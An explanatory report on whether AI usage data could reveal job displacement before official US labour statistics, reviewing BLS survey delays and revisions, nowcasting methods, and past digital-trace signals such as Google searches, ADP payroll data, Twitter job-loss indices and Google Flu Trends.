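# Can AI usage data reveal job losses before official statistics do?

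## Official job figures and how late they arrive

Governments count jobs with surveys and tax records, and they publish the counts weeks or months after the period they describe. Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep logs of what people and firms ask those systems to do, and some publish summaries sorted by occupation. If AI is taking over paid work, these *usage data* might show it before the official figures do. The U.S. Labor Department has signed data-sharing agreements with several large technology companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*.

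*Displacement* means loss of work because AI does tasks that people were paid to do. It includes layoffs and jobs that employers would once have filled but now leave empty. A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present or very recent value of a statistic that nobody has published yet. A *leading indicator* is a series that regularly changes direction before the outcome of interest does. Usage data could work as a nowcast without being a leading indicator, because a nowcast only has to be available before the official figure, while a leading indicator has to change before the jobs are lost. A *revision* is a change that a statistical agency makes to a figure after publishing it, and a *vintage* is the figure as it stood on a given date.

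How much earlier AI usage data could reveal job losses depends on which official figure they are compared with. The US unemployment rate comes out about three weeks after the week it describes, so usage data could be at most about three weeks earlier. Reliable figures by occupation, age or employer take many months, and there are none that combine all three. Usage data that worked at that level of detail could reveal job losses a year or more earlier.

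### The monthly jobs report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, normally issues its jobs report on the first Friday of the month. The report combines two surveys, and the October edition of BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) explains how each works.

For the Current Population Survey (CPS), or household survey, Census Bureau interviewers question a sample of about 60,000 eligible households about a single week, generally the one containing the 12th of the month. They count people as unemployed if they had no work that week, were available to work and had actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. People who expect their employer to recall them from a layoff count as unemployed even if they have not looked.

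BLS collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies for the Current Employment Statistics (CES), or employer survey. Their worksites account for roughly 26 percent of nonfarm payroll jobs. The CES counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two payroll jobs is counted twice. It excludes the self-employed.

Both surveys are fast by the standards of official statistics. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, puts the gap between survey period and publication at about three weeks. All 14 experts interviewed for the report thought this was quick enough for policy and business decisions, but some said monthly figures can be too infrequent when conditions change suddenly. One recalled that the business closures of March 2020 did not show up fully until the May report.

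The first number is provisional, though. In 2024 about 60 percent of the employer sample had answered by the first release and about 90 percent by the third, so BLS revises each month's job growth twice as late answers come in. It then revises again when it has better records. GAO traced July 2023 through five vintages:

- 187,000 new jobs in the first report, in August 2023
- 157,000 in September 2023
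- 236,000 in October 2023
- 184,000 after the annual correction of February 2024
- 148,000 after the correction of February 2025

A forecast that matched any one of these figures exactly would have missed another by at least 49,000. Revisions for more recent months have been just as large. BLS first estimated job growth in September 2026 at 29,000, raised the estimate to 60,000 a month later, and then cut it to 3,000 in the November edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December. That edition also reported an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent and a loss of 6,000 payroll jobs. A monthly change in the employer survey has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so a loss of 6,000 can't be distinguished from no change.

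The annual correction, or benchmark revision, replaces the survey's estimate for March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. For March 2025 it lowered the estimate by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, according to BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The average revision over the previous ten years, ignoring sign, was 0.2 percent. One source of these errors is the model BLS uses to estimate jobs gained and lost as businesses open and close. The model has relied on past patterns, and GAO notes that it can lead to larger revisions when the economy changes suddenly, as in the recession of 2007 to 2009. An early signal of job losses would be most useful during such changes.

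In the latest correction, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the monthly survey overstated employment in March 2026 by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent. The final figure is due in February 2027. Larger errors in individual industries partly cancelled out in that total. The survey had overstated employment in wholesale trade by 1.4 percent and understated it in transportation and warehousing by 2 percent. In the information sector, which includes software publishing, it had missed 87,000 jobs, or 3 percent. Anyone who took weak monthly figures for that sector as early damage from AI would have been misled in part by survey error.

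### Fewer answers and a missing month

The surveys are also losing respondents. Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 percent in the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent in the employer survey, according to GAO. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* finds that the response rate for the employer survey has begun to level off, while rates for household surveys have kept falling.

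A survey with a low response rate can still produce accurate figures. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covers the years since 2021, and BLS has not released its own assessments of the employer survey.

The household survey has become less precise. Twenty years ago each respondent represented about 2,100 people, and now each represents about 3,500. A net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the unemployment rate by a tenth of a point. These numbers come from BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), which also treats the loss of precision as a timeliness problem. Two decades ago, one month of data was enough to establish that a 0.18-point change in the unemployment rate was statistically significant. It now takes two months, which in practice adds a month of delay that release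 calendars don't show.

BLS has cut detail first, lowering its target for employer survey estimates published each month from 25,450 to 22,900 between fiscal years 2020 and 2025. It no longer reports some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing.

The federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 stopped all work on the household survey. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* lists the effects. The September report came out on 20 November, more than six weeks late. Nobody interviewed households about October, then or afterwards, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month and no household survey estimates for the fourth quarter. In November the response rate dropped to 64.0 percent, the lowest on record, and the change in unemployment needed for statistical significance rose from 0.21 to 0.26 points.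 The employer survey did produce a payroll figure for October, which now stands at a loss of 140,000 jobs.

According to Rodgers in *A Missing Piece*, October 2025 is the only gap in the public monthly household series since January 1976. The survey interviews households at the same addresses for four months, pauses for eight and interviews them for four more, which lets researchers link the records and see who moves from work into unemployment. The gap removes every link that starts or ends in October 2025. The groups of households that entered the survey between July and October of 2024, and between July and October of 2025, will have at most seven interviews instead of eight.

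### Claims, openings and payroll records

Weekly claims for unemployment insurance are the fastest official series. States pass on how many people file for benefits, and the Labor Department publishes the total. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims in late September 2026 were below 200,000 for the second week in a row.

Unemployment claims are a poor guide to displacement, however, because they cover only people who file. Independent contractors and people without a recent job are generally not eligible, and BLS has estimated that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits (Beech 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*). If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates, most of the graduates left without work will never appear in the claims data.

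The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) comes closer to measuring this kind of loss because it tracks openings, hires and separations each month. Beech puts its sample at roughly 16,000 establishments and notes that it doesn't break results down by occupation. A hiring freeze for junior programmers could therefore be hidden in the total for their industry. JOLTS has also lost more respondents than the two larger surveys. Its response rate fell from 68 percent in April 2014 to about 33 percent a decade later, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

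Payroll tax records avoid most sampling problems, but they take longer to publish. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) draws on the unemployment insurance filings of nearly all employers and covers about 97 percent of employment. BLS uses its count for benchmark revisions. BLS published the release for the fourth quarter of 2025, *County Employment and Wages* (2026), on 2 June 2026, five months after the quarter ended.

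The Census Bureau uses state wage records to link workers to their employers over time and publishes summaries as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). According to Beech, these lag by four to six months.

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics program (OEWS), an employer survey, provides detailed data on about 830 occupations. Its estimates refer to May of each year and normally appear in late March or early April of the following year, according to BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The delay is therefore about ten months, although Beech puts it at about six.

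The table compares the seven sources, with delays as they stood in 2026.

| Source | What it measures | Occupational detail | Delay before publication | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS (household survey) | Employment and unemployment, monthly, with age and other personal traits | Yes, but from a small sample | About 3 weeks after the survey week | Seasonally adjusted figures stay open to revision for 5 years |
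| CES (employer survey) | Payroll jobs, hours and pay by industry, monthly | None | About 3 weeks after the survey period | Twice in the next two months, then yearly benchmarks (−0.5% for March 2025) |
| JOLTS | Openings, hires and separations by industry, monthly | None | About 4 weeks after the month ends | A preliminary figure, then a final one |
| Unemployment insurance claims | People filing for benefits, weekly | None in the weekly totals | Less than a week | First figure updated the following week |
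| QCEW | Jobs and wages from tax records, by industry and county, quarterly | None | About 5 months after the quarter ends | Later releases can change earlier quarters |
| QWI | Employment, hires and earnings by industry and worker traits, quarterly | None | 4 to 6 months | Later releases can change earlier quarters |
| OEWS | Jobs and wages by occupation, yearly | About 830 occupations | About 10 months after the May reference date | No regular revision, but each estimate reuses older survey data |

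### Occupation, age and employer

AI can do some tasks and not others, so job losses would probably begin in particular occupations, perhaps among particular workers in them, while total employment hardly changed. A researcher looking for these losses would want to know each worker's occupation and age, and whether their employer had adopted AI.

No official source combines workers' occupation, age and employer. The Current Population Survey (CPS) records occupation and age, but it doesn't connect people to what their firm is doing, and its sampling error for a single occupation is large. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey asks employers about their workers' occupations but not their ages. The records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) link workers' ages to their employers but don't include occupation, although some states have begun to add job titles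 to their wage records.

The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Beech points out that nobody has linked the answers to employment records, even though the bureau holds both. The Current Population Survey includes extra questions about displaced workers only every other January, which is far too seldom for an early warning.

Most attempts to fill this gap with usage data depend on two federal classifications. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) codes every job by the work performed, using 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department, describes the tasks and skills of more than 900 occupations, but its entries are updated infrequently and some of its data date from 2006.

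The OEWS has by far the most occupational detail and uses the same SOC codes, but BLS advises against using it to track change over time, partly because the codes themselves change. Data scientists, for instance, got their own code in the 2018 SOC and have no OEWS figures before May 2021.

The survey's design causes a more fundamental delay. One round of questionnaires is too small to support estimates for hundreds of occupations in hundreds of local areas, so BLS pools six rounds, or panels, collected over three years. The May 2023 estimates, for example, used the panels from November 2020 to May 2023. In each new set of estimates, two new panels replace the two oldest. BLS adjusts the total number of jobs to current levels, but it assumes that the mix of occupations within an industry changes slowly. When the mix changes quickly, the estimates are in effect a three-year moving average,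 so a sudden fall in one occupation appears "only gradually".

Suppose employers cut employment in an occupation by 12 percent in the summer of 2026 and nothing else changed. Only two of the six panels behind the May 2027 estimate would postdate the cut, so if the panels are weighted equally, that estimate would show a fall of about 4 percent. On its usual calendar, BLS would publish it in the spring of 2028. The May 2028 estimate would show a fall of about 8 percent, and the May 2029 estimate, published in the spring of 2030, would show the full 12 percent.

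## How nowcasts work and where digital traces have improved them

Economists who can't wait for an official job figure can estimate it from data that arrive sooner. One source is *digital trace data*, the records people leave as a by-product of using a digital service. Economists have used web searches to predict US unemployment since at least 2005, and later added online job advertisements and social media posts. To judge whether a trace has helped, they need to know how accurate the forecast would have been without it.

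### The baseline and the signal

Suppose the aim is to estimate this month's unemployment rate before BLS publishes it. A simple forecast uses only the previous month's rate:

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the unemployment rate in month t, y(t−1) is the rate one month earlier, and e(t) is the error, the part the equation doesn't predict. The forecaster picks the values of a and b that best fit past months. Economists call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). It is the *baseline model*, which gives the forecast anyone could make without the new signal. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.95, a rate of 4.0 percent last month gives a forecast of 0.2 + 0.95 × 4.0, or 4.0 percent.

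The nowcast adds an early signal:

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + c·x(t) + e(t)

The signal x(t) is something the forecaster already knows about month t, such as how far Google searches about unemployment benefits are above normal. The coefficient c measures how much the unemployment rate tends to rise with each extra point of x. If c is 0.02 and searches are 10 points above normal, the forecast rises by 0.2 points to 4.2 percent. In practice, a and b would also change a little, because the forecaster estimates all three together. If BLS then reports 4.3 percent, the baseline was off by 0.3 points and the nowcast by 0.1.

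The proper way to compare the nowcast with the baseline is an *out-of-sample test*. The forecaster estimates both equations on data up to month t−1, forecasts month t, records the two errors, adds month t to the data and repeats. If the baseline is off by 0.20 points on average over five years and the nowcast by 0.17, the gain is (0.20 − 0.17) / 0.20, or 15 percent. One good month is weak evidence, and so is a good fit to past data, because adding even a column of random numbers to an equation like this almost always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it.

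Many studies measure accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so a few weeks of crisis can determine the result of a test that covers several years.

A 15 percent gain also means less if the baseline is weak. Professional forecasters already read the news and watch unemployment claims, so their average forecast, the consensus, is usually harder to beat than an AR(1). The test should also use the official figures as they stood at the time of each forecast, because later revisions contain information that nobody had then.

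### Data that arrive on different dates

Search data are available daily, unemployment claims weekly and the unemployment rate monthly. Averaging the daily figures into a monthly one hides whether a rise came early in the month or in its last few days. Mixed-frequency models keep this information by entering each day or week as a separate term in the equation. Some force the weights on those terms to follow a smooth curve, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate, while others estimate each weight separately.

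Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2021), in *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, took the second approach to forecast weekly unemployment claims. They used 722 predictors: search volumes for 103 terms on each of seven days, plus an earlier week's claims. Their data began in 2005 and their test in 2015, so they had at most about 520 weeks of data for the first forecast. Ordinary regression can't estimate 722 weights from 520 observations, so they used machine-learning methods that shrink most of the weights toward zero, along with neural networks.

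A dynamic factor model treats many data series as noisy measures of a few unobserved factors, such as the general state of the labor market. Each time a new figure comes out, the Kalman filter compares it with the model's forecast and adjusts the estimates of those factors. Series with less noise cause larger adjustments. A series that hasn't come out yet causes none, so the model can run on any date with whatever data is available.

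In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) estimated a small model of this kind at the Federal Reserve Board. The hidden movement was the true monthly change in private employment, and the two noisy series were BLS's employer survey and an index they built from the records of ADP, a payroll processor. The best combination weighted the two series nearly equally. Its standard error was about 34,000 jobs, compared with 65,000 for the employer survey alone.

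### Google searches and unemployment claims

Two economists at Google were among the first to test whether searches could help predict weekly claims for unemployment insurance. Varian and Choi (2009) outlined the idea in *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*, and Choi and Varian (2011) reported a fuller test in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, using data from January 2004 to July 2011. Google Trends is a public index of the share of all searches that are for a given term. Choi and Varian's baseline was an AR(1), a model that predicts each week's claims from the previous week's. Its coefficient was 0.98, so it predicted that claims would barely change from one week to the next. They then added two categories of searches to the model, one about jobs and one about welfare and unemployment.

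Over the whole test, adding search data raised the average forecast error from 3.37 to 3.68 percent, an increase of about 9 percent (the paper gives 5.95 percent, which doesn't match its own figures). During the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, adding it reduced the error from 3.98 to 3.44 percent, an improvement of 13.6 percent. The largest improvement, 22 percent, came between March and May 2009, around the peak in claims. Choi and Varian identified such turning points from the finished series, so a forecaster at the time would not have known when to rely on the searches.

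Results for the monthly unemployment rate have been steadier. In *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment*, models with an index of job searches beat models without it in test periods that started before, during and after that recession. Maas's model in *Short‐term forecasting of the US unemployment rate* combined weekly searches and claims with monthly data. It mostly beat two benchmarks, but was less accurate for forecasts further ahead.

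New unemployment claims were much harder to predict in the spring of 2020. *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* (Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rose from about 252,000 to 2.9 million in the week ending 21 March. An AR(1) model could not have predicted that rise, and professional forecasters also missed it. A model in the paper based on past claims and the consensus forecast predicted 327,200.

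Williams (2020), in *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims using Google Searches*, published a forecast on 23 March, three days before the official claims figures came out. Williams used only searches for "unemployment office", because searches on the broader topic of unemployment benefits had also spiked in 2014, when a federal program of extended benefits expired. Searches for "unemployment office" rose about sevenfold in the week the forecast covered, and the model predicted just over 1.6 million claims, which was roughly twice the previous record but still about 45 percent too low. Williams had warned that the model was extrapolating far beyond its data, but the forecast still showed that an unprecedented wave of layoffs was under way. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that the few forecasters who were not surprised that spring had typically used early daily reports from individual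 states, high-frequency data such as Google Trends, or both.

Borup and colleagues later simulated how a more elaborate model would have performed between January 2015 and August 2020. With search data, its root mean squared error was up to 63 percent lower than that of an autoregressive baseline. For claims without seasonal adjustment, the average reduction in error was about 25 percent ten days before the official release and about 55 percent three days before it, when the model had search data for the full week. Most of the improvement came during the pandemic. Before 2020, past claims were the most important predictor in all their models, and terms such as "file for unemployment" became much more important only during the crisis.

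Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, reached a less favorable result for the same spring. Their best model in the first weeks relied on the dates on which states declared an emergency instead of on searches, using what happened in states that had declared early to forecast the others. Google Trends models beat autoregressions at first, but some alternative did better in nearly every period, and every model missed the initial jump. This was a harder test for searches than the one by Borup and colleagues, because Larson and Sinclair used one search word and only the first two days of the week they were forecasting, while Borup and colleagues used 103 terms and, by the last few days before the release, the whole week. Even so, the success of the emergency-date model shows that a digital trace can improve on forecasts from a series'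 own past and still add less than a simple public fact.

The relation between searches and claims has been fairly stable across sudden local shocks. After Hurricane Ian, claims and searches in Florida, measured relative to the whole country, moved roughly one for one in percentage terms. The Chicago Fed found that this ratio was well within the range for hurricanes Katrina, Sandy and Harvey, which all struck before the pandemic.

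### Payroll records count jobs

ADP's payroll records measure employment directly, while searches only correlate with it, and that correlation can change. A person who looks up unemployment benefits may have lost a job, may be afraid of losing one or may just be curious. When a business that uses ADP goes from 50 employees to 45, it has five fewer jobs. The main weakness of payroll records is that they cover only the businesses that hire the payroll company.

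Cajner and colleagues had records for about 26 million workers, a fifth of private employment in the United States. They calculated growth only at businesses that appeared in two consecutive weeks, so that a new client wouldn't be counted as new jobs. They then weighted the businesses by size and industry to match official counts.

The ADP index was most useful at the start of the 2008 recession. By August 2008, the employer survey, as published at the time, showed a loss of about 750,000 jobs, and the ADP index showed a loss of about 1 million. The revised official figure is 1.4 million. But from 2013 to 2017 the index overstated job growth every year, in one year by about a million jobs. Over ten years, it was further from the final counts on average than the employer survey.

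In ordinary months the improvement was small. Cajner and colleagues started with a model that included past employment, unemployment claims and market expectations of the coming jobs report. Adding the ADP index lowered the model's typical error from 84,000 to 80,000 jobs, or about 5 percent. They calculated those errors on the same data used to estimate the model, which probably makes the index look more useful than it is. There was also little room to improve. In a separate out-of-sample test for 2013 to 2017, forecasts with ADP data had an error of 70,700 jobs. Sampling error in the official figure alone accounts for about 65,000, and a forecaster could get below that only by predicting the survey's random noise.

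Cajner and colleagues concluded that payroll records are mainly useful for producing more timely and more detailed estimates, rather than for predicting the next BLS figure. ADP now has a weekly employment series, which Berger follows alongside unemployment claims and job postings. Economists have also used ADP's records to look for effects of AI on young workers.

### The Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast

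In September 2025 the Chicago Fed (2025) began publishing an estimate of the unemployment rate twice a month. The first version appears 7 to 10 days before the official jobs report and the second 1 to 2 days before it. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, describe how it works. The model combines 13 series, including claims, Google searches, job postings from Indeed and Lightcast, and online surveys by the polling company Morning Consult. From these it estimates the rate at which workers leave or lose jobs (separations) and the rate at which people leave unemployment (job finding). If both rates stayed constant, unemployment would settle at

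separation rate / (separation rate + job-finding rate)

For example, if the separation rate stayed at 1.2 percent a month and the job-finding rate at 28.8 percent, the unemployment rate would settle at 1.2 / (1.2 + 28.8), or 4 percent. A second equation forecasts the official rate from changes in this figure.

Brave and colleagues tested the method on the months from January 2018 to March 2026, leaving out the last quarter of 2025 because of the government shutdown. The method's average error was 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for the consensus forecast and 0.30 for a forecast of no change. The method's average error was 0.15 when they used government data as first published. The official monthly change in the unemployment rate has a 90 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.22 points from sampling error alone.

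These are large gains, but official data account for most of them. When Brave and colleagues removed the consensus forecast, the two claims series and the two series from JOLTS, the average error rose to 0.27 points, which is only 11 percent better than assuming no change and worse than the consensus. This comparison may somewhat understate the value of private data, since most of the private series begin in late 2020 or early 2021, too late to cover the surge in which they might have helped most. The full model's advantage was statistically significant for just under two years around the pandemic. In calmer periods, the model did about as well as the other two forecasts.

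The model also can't run for long without the statistic it predicts. Because BLS cancelled the October 2025 household survey, the bank had no official October rate to start from when it estimated November's. It had to adjust the model first, as investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025) reported.

### Job loss in social media posts

*Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* describes a job-loss index built by counting phrases such as "lost my job" on Twitter. The index predicted 15 to 20 percent of the variance in the errors in the consensus forecast of unemployment claims, so it contained some information that professional forecasters had missed.

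Lee and colleagues replaced the list of phrases with a language model, JoblessBERT, and applied it to public Twitter posts by 31.5 million US users. A list of 75 phrases found 29 percent of the posts disclosing unemployment, while JoblessBERT found 77 percent, partly because it recognized slang and misspellings. With either method, about 93 percent of the flagged posts were actual disclosures. They then calculated the share of active users who disclosed unemployment in each seven-day window. Because Twitter users are younger than the population, they reweighted the results by estimated age, gender and location.

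The baseline already included both past claims and the consensus forecast. Over 156 weeks from 2020 to 2022, adding the JoblessBERT index cut the root mean squared error by an average of 54.3 percent across the two weeks before each release, compared with 28.5 percent for the phrase list. Two days before the end of the week in which claims reached 2.9 million, the JoblessBERT model forecast 2.66 million. It beat the baseline in each of the three years, so the gain didn't come only from the spring of 2020. For individual states, which have no consensus forecast, its errors were 28.4 percent lower than those of a baseline that already included Google searches.

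Twitter, now X, has restricted access to its data since 2023. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their work hard to repeat in real time, and they present it as a proof of concept.

The table sets out the main tests.

| Study | Early signal | Target | Period | Baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Varian | Google searches | Weekly claims | 2004 to July 2011 | Previous week's claims | 9% higher overall, 13.6% lower in the recession |
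| Borup and colleagues | Daily Google searches | Weekly claims | January 2015 to August 2020 | Past claims | Up to 63% lower |
| Cajner and colleagues | ADP payroll records | Monthly private employment | January 2007 to September 2018 | Past employment, claims and market expectations | About 5% lower (in sample) |
| Brave and colleagues | 13 official and private series | Monthly unemployment rate | January 2018 to March 2026 | Consensus forecast | 36% lower |
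| Lee and colleagues | Twitter posts | Weekly claims | 2020 to 2022 | Past claims and consensus forecast | 54.3% lower |

The three largest gains all come from periods that include the spring of 2020, when almost any timely signal of layoffs would have beaten a forecast based on past data.

### Why these signals worked

People search for an unemployment office or post about losing a job because they have lost one or expect to, so these signals are very directly connected to job loss. The relation tends to weaken as searches become less directly connected to the event being predicted. In *Information-Seeking Patterns During the COVID-19 Pandemic Across the United States*, searches about applying for unemployment had a correlation of 0.96 with the following week's claims. Searches for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, had a correlation of 0.55 with applications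 a month later, and searches about a recession or stock market crash had no correlation with share prices. A request for an AI system to write code or draft a contract is less directly connected to job loss than any benefits search, because it may or may not lead an employer to cut staff.

These signals appear at about the time people lose their jobs, so they are nowcasts of job loss more than leading indicators. They were available a few days before the official figures, or two weeks at best.

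Google searches about unemployment are also much better at detecting layoffs than a shortage of vacancies. In the 13-series model, these searches move with job separations, while job postings move with job finding. Williams notes that unemployment rose in early 2008 mainly because hiring slowed, and that new unemployment claims stayed fairly low for most of that year. Brave and colleagues attribute almost 80 percent of the rise in their underlying unemployment measure since early 2023 to people finding work less easily. Searches for benefits would therefore miss most of a hiring freeze, just as claims do.

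Frequent official figures were just as important. Unemployment claims are published every week, so forecasters can quickly check their last estimate. Choi and Varian, and Larson and Sinclair, re-estimated their equations before each new forecast, which let the coefficients adjust when people's behavior changed. Lee and colleagues estimated their equation once, on data from 2016 to 2019, but used the latest published claims in each forecast. Without such corrections, a relationship that used to predict well can fail unnoticed for a long time, as happened with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches.

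BLS publishes its figures by occupation once a year, which is not often enough for this kind of correction. Lee and colleagues had 156 official figures to check their forecasts against, and a test with that many annual figures would take 156 years.

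## Where digital traces misled forecasters

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its failure is the best documented of any nowcast built on digital traces, because its estimates could be checked against the official count that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish every week. Economists had similar trouble with an index of job loss built from Twitter posts, a count of online job advertisements, and the public search data behind many of their forecasts.

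### Google Flu Trends

The CDC reports the share of visits to a sample of doctors that are for flu-like illness, one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out to estimate the same figure within a day. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches from 2003 on. They then tested every query on its own against the CDC's figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. The 45 best queries, added together, gave the closest match to weeks they had held back, and these went into the final equation:

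logit(P) = β0 + β1·logit(Q) + e

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent. Unlike the nowcasts of unemployment claims described earlier, the equation has no term for last week's official figure, so it did not use the CDC's latest count to correct its estimates.

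On 42 further weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. This was an out-of-sample test, but an easy one. The CDC had supplied no regional figures for weeks outside the flu season, so Ginsberg and colleagues fitted and tested the equation on flu-season weeks. Any query that becomes more common every winter would do well in such a test, whether or not it had anything to do with flu. Nineteen of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball.

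Google Flu Trends almost entirely missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic, which reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) added up the weekly illness above the normal seasonal level and found that Google's estimates came to 3 percent of the official total. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and CDC staff, put the correlation between Google's estimates and the official data at 0.29 for March to August 2009, compared with 0.91 before the pandemic.

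The main cause was a change in what people searched for. Nearly half of the search volume in the original model (48 percent) concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and in 2009 people searched for these less than expected from the number of flu visits. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still closely tracked the official count. Cook and colleagues add that the official measure may have shifted too, because people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic.

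Google rebuilt its Flu Trends model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, of which 72 percent contained the word "flu", up from 14 percent. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures for the first wave, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. Google also replaced its published estimates with the new model's estimates for the same dates. Anyone who downloaded the series afterwards would have seen estimates that captured 94 percent of the excess illness in the spring of 2009, whereas the live version had captured 3 percent. A fair test therefore needs both the signal and the official statistic as they stood at the time.

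The second Google Flu Trends model erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it put flu-like illness at 10.6 percent of doctor visits, compared with the CDC's 6.1 percent. Olson and colleagues found that it overstated excess illness over the whole season by a factor of 2.7 and placed the peak three weeks late. Its estimates still explained 90 percent of the week-to-week variation in the official series, because correlation ignores scale. A series that is always double the true figure can correlate perfectly with it. The overestimates had started well before that winter, and the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

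Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, the best-known critics of Google Flu Trends, blamed its errors on overfitting and on changes to Google's search service. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, they wrote that such problems are not inherent to forecasting with big data.

*Overfitting* means choosing an equation that matches accidents in past data. Ginsberg and colleagues compared 50 million queries with 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). If one in a million irrelevant queries had matched the flu figures by luck, 50 would have scored well, more than the final model contained.

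The changes to the search service came at about the time the overestimates began. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone with a cold could now type "fever", see flu listed as a possibility and go on to search for flu. Searches about treating flu and telling it from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the queries in the model and outsiders couldn't check whether the affected searches were among them. The usual alternative explanation, alarming news coverage, could account for a spike in one winter but hardly for two years of high estimates. Olson and colleagues suggest that the epidemics also differed in timing, geography and the ages of those infected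 from those Google had used to fit the model.

Comparing Google's flu estimates with a simple baseline would have exposed the problem, whatever its cause. A forecast using only past CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36 percent lower than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to that forecast reduced the error to 52 percent below Google's, so the searches still contained useful information. Much of the error in Google's estimates came from relying on searches alone.

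Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that combines the two sources. In simplified form it is

y(t) = a + b1·y(t−1) + … + b52·y(t−52) + c1·x1(t) + … + c100·x100(t) + e(t)

where y is the official flu figure and each x is the volume of one search term. The model estimates all its coefficients again every week from the latest 104 weeks of data. There are more coefficients than weeks, so the method shrinks most of them to zero. Yang and colleagues report that on average only 14 of 100 search terms stayed in the model each week. A term that stops tracking flu gradually loses its weight, and the past official figures dampen sudden jumps in searches. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applies the method in eight Latin American countries, gives overreaction to news reports as one possible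 source of such jumps.

ARGO was more accurate than Google Flu Trends on every measure that Yang and colleagues used. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* extended ARGO to individual states, where it also beat a model based only on the previous 52 weeks of official data. The state version included electronic health records, so the whole gain can't be attributed to searches. Google recalibrated Flu Trends once more for the 2013–14 season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks.

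### The Twitter job-loss index

*Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, a University of Michigan study, shows the danger of selecting phrases automatically. When the researchers ranked phrases on Twitter by their correlation with unemployment, none of the top 100 had any plausible connection to it. They therefore chose phrases by hand, such as "lost my job" and "laid off", and checked how people used them. They dropped "lost" followed by "work" because it was mostly about computer problems.

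They had a sample of roughly 10 percent of all tweets from July 2011 to early November 2013. Of the 19.3 billion tweets in the sample, about 2.4 million matched a phrase. They combined ten phrase counts into a single factor, a weighted average that captures as much of the counts' shared movement as possible. Each week they re-estimated the relation between this factor and unemployment claims, using all the data since July 2011, and used it to predict that week's claims.

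Some distortions remained despite the choice of phrases. Mentions of "pink slip" jumped in December 2012, probably because of an advertising campaign for boots with that name. Tweets about unemployment were about a third more frequent in weeks when BLS published its jobs report, so people were partly discussing the official figure the index was meant to anticipate. The researchers removed this second effect statistically.

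The index did well at first. It predicted part of the error in professional forecasts, and it was once more accurate than the official series. In one week of September 2013, a holiday and a computer update made reported claims in California fall by about 25,000, and the index correctly showed no such fall. The University of Michigan's *Twitter, Big Data, and Job Numbers* reports that Shapiro, one of the researchers, thought Twitter might be a faster and more accurate source than surveys.

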